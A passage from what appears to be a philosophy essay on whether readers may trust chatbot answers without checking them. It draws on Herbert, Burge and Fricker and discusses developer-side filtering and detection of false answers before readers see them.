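Another response is that the reader doesn't need a cue. If a chatbot is right 99 percent of the time about capital cities, a reader who believes all its answers about them will have reliable beliefs. This is Herbert's redundancy argument, applied to a machine. He attributes human speakers' honesty to social norms, which don't constrain a model in the same way, but for reliability it doesn't matter whether guilt or good engineering keeps the share of true answers high.

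Tyler Burge's defence of trust without monitoring is harder to extend to chatbots. As Herbert explains it, people are entitled to accept what is intelligible and presented as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to, because a source that presents something this way is presumably rational. But a language model presents true and false statements in the same intelligible prose, so the prose is poor evidence of anything like rationality behind a particular answer. Burge could reply that readers don't need such evidence to be entitled to accept the answer. But then what a reader knows about chatbots' false answers might already give her a stronger reason not to accept it.

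The main problem with dropping the requirement is that a policy that works for capital cities can fail badly elsewhere. A reader who believed every answer the small Llama model gave to questions that combined several facts would end up with mostly false beliefs. To use the policy safely, she has to know where the model is usually right, which is the kind of evidence local reductionism requires. She could stop monitoring individual answers and still require evidence about the source. But she would then resemble Polyanna, the hearer who would have believed what she was told even if there had been signs against it, and she might not notice if an update made the model worse.

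### Filtering answers before readers see them

The last section of Fricker's *Unreliable Testimony* suggests a way to put less of the burden on the reader. Fricker compares testimony to memory, which philosophers don't usually require people to test before believing. Trusting memory this way works only because what people store is mostly correct. If they regularly stored dreams as memories of real events, they would need to filter their memories when recalling them.

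Testimony also has two stages, in which a speaker makes a statement and a hearer then accepts or rejects it. Fricker says that if hearers are bad at catching false statements, one can either train them or prevent the kinds of false testimony they can't detect.

Fricker was writing about people, but the point applies easily to chatbots. Suppose a developer's program checks the 1,000 answers before anyone sees them, blocking 80 of the 100 false ones and 90 of the 900 true ones. About 98 percent of the remaining answers are true, and a reader who believes them all does better than the invented pharmacist did with the unfiltered answers.

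Developers can also use evidence that readers don't have. Tan and colleagues trained a program to detect repeated errors from a model's internal activity, then added information from a second model that had processed the same answer. For a Llama model's answers to science questions, the addition raised the AUROC on repeated errors from 0.79 to 0.87. Semantic entropy scored 0.46. A reader could ask a second chatbot to assess the answer, but she couldn't examine its internal activity.

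Developers need a reason to take this trouble. Fricker notes that speakers are more careful about the truth when false testimony has consequences, such as friends' disapproval, professional penalties for manipulating data, or prosecution for perjury. Nobody can shame or prosecute a language model, but courts, regulators and customers can penalise the company that supplies it. A hospital that reviewed its chatbot's answers about medicines and accepted liability for mistakes would have a reason to be careful, and would partly meet Sparrow et al.'s demand that somebody accept responsibility for a machine's output.

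But the reader would depend on a filter she can't inspect. She would need evidence that it works, and most of it would come from the company or from outside testers. The company has reasons to filter less than it could, because a chatbot that often declines to answer may lose users and score worse on benchmarks. Penalties work only if somebody discovers the errors and traces them to the company. A filter that removes only the obvious errors may even make the rest harder to notice.

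Filtering alone doesn't satisfy Fricker's requirement, which applies to the hearer. But it could extend the default position that readers may already have on chatbots' answers about capital cities to subjects such as common medicines. If everybody knew that the hospital chatbot's answers were nearly always right, Ruth could assume it was right about the syrup, provided she would notice if it contradicted the label. She couldn't assume the same about a chatbot that nobody had tested on medicines, even if it gave an identical answer.
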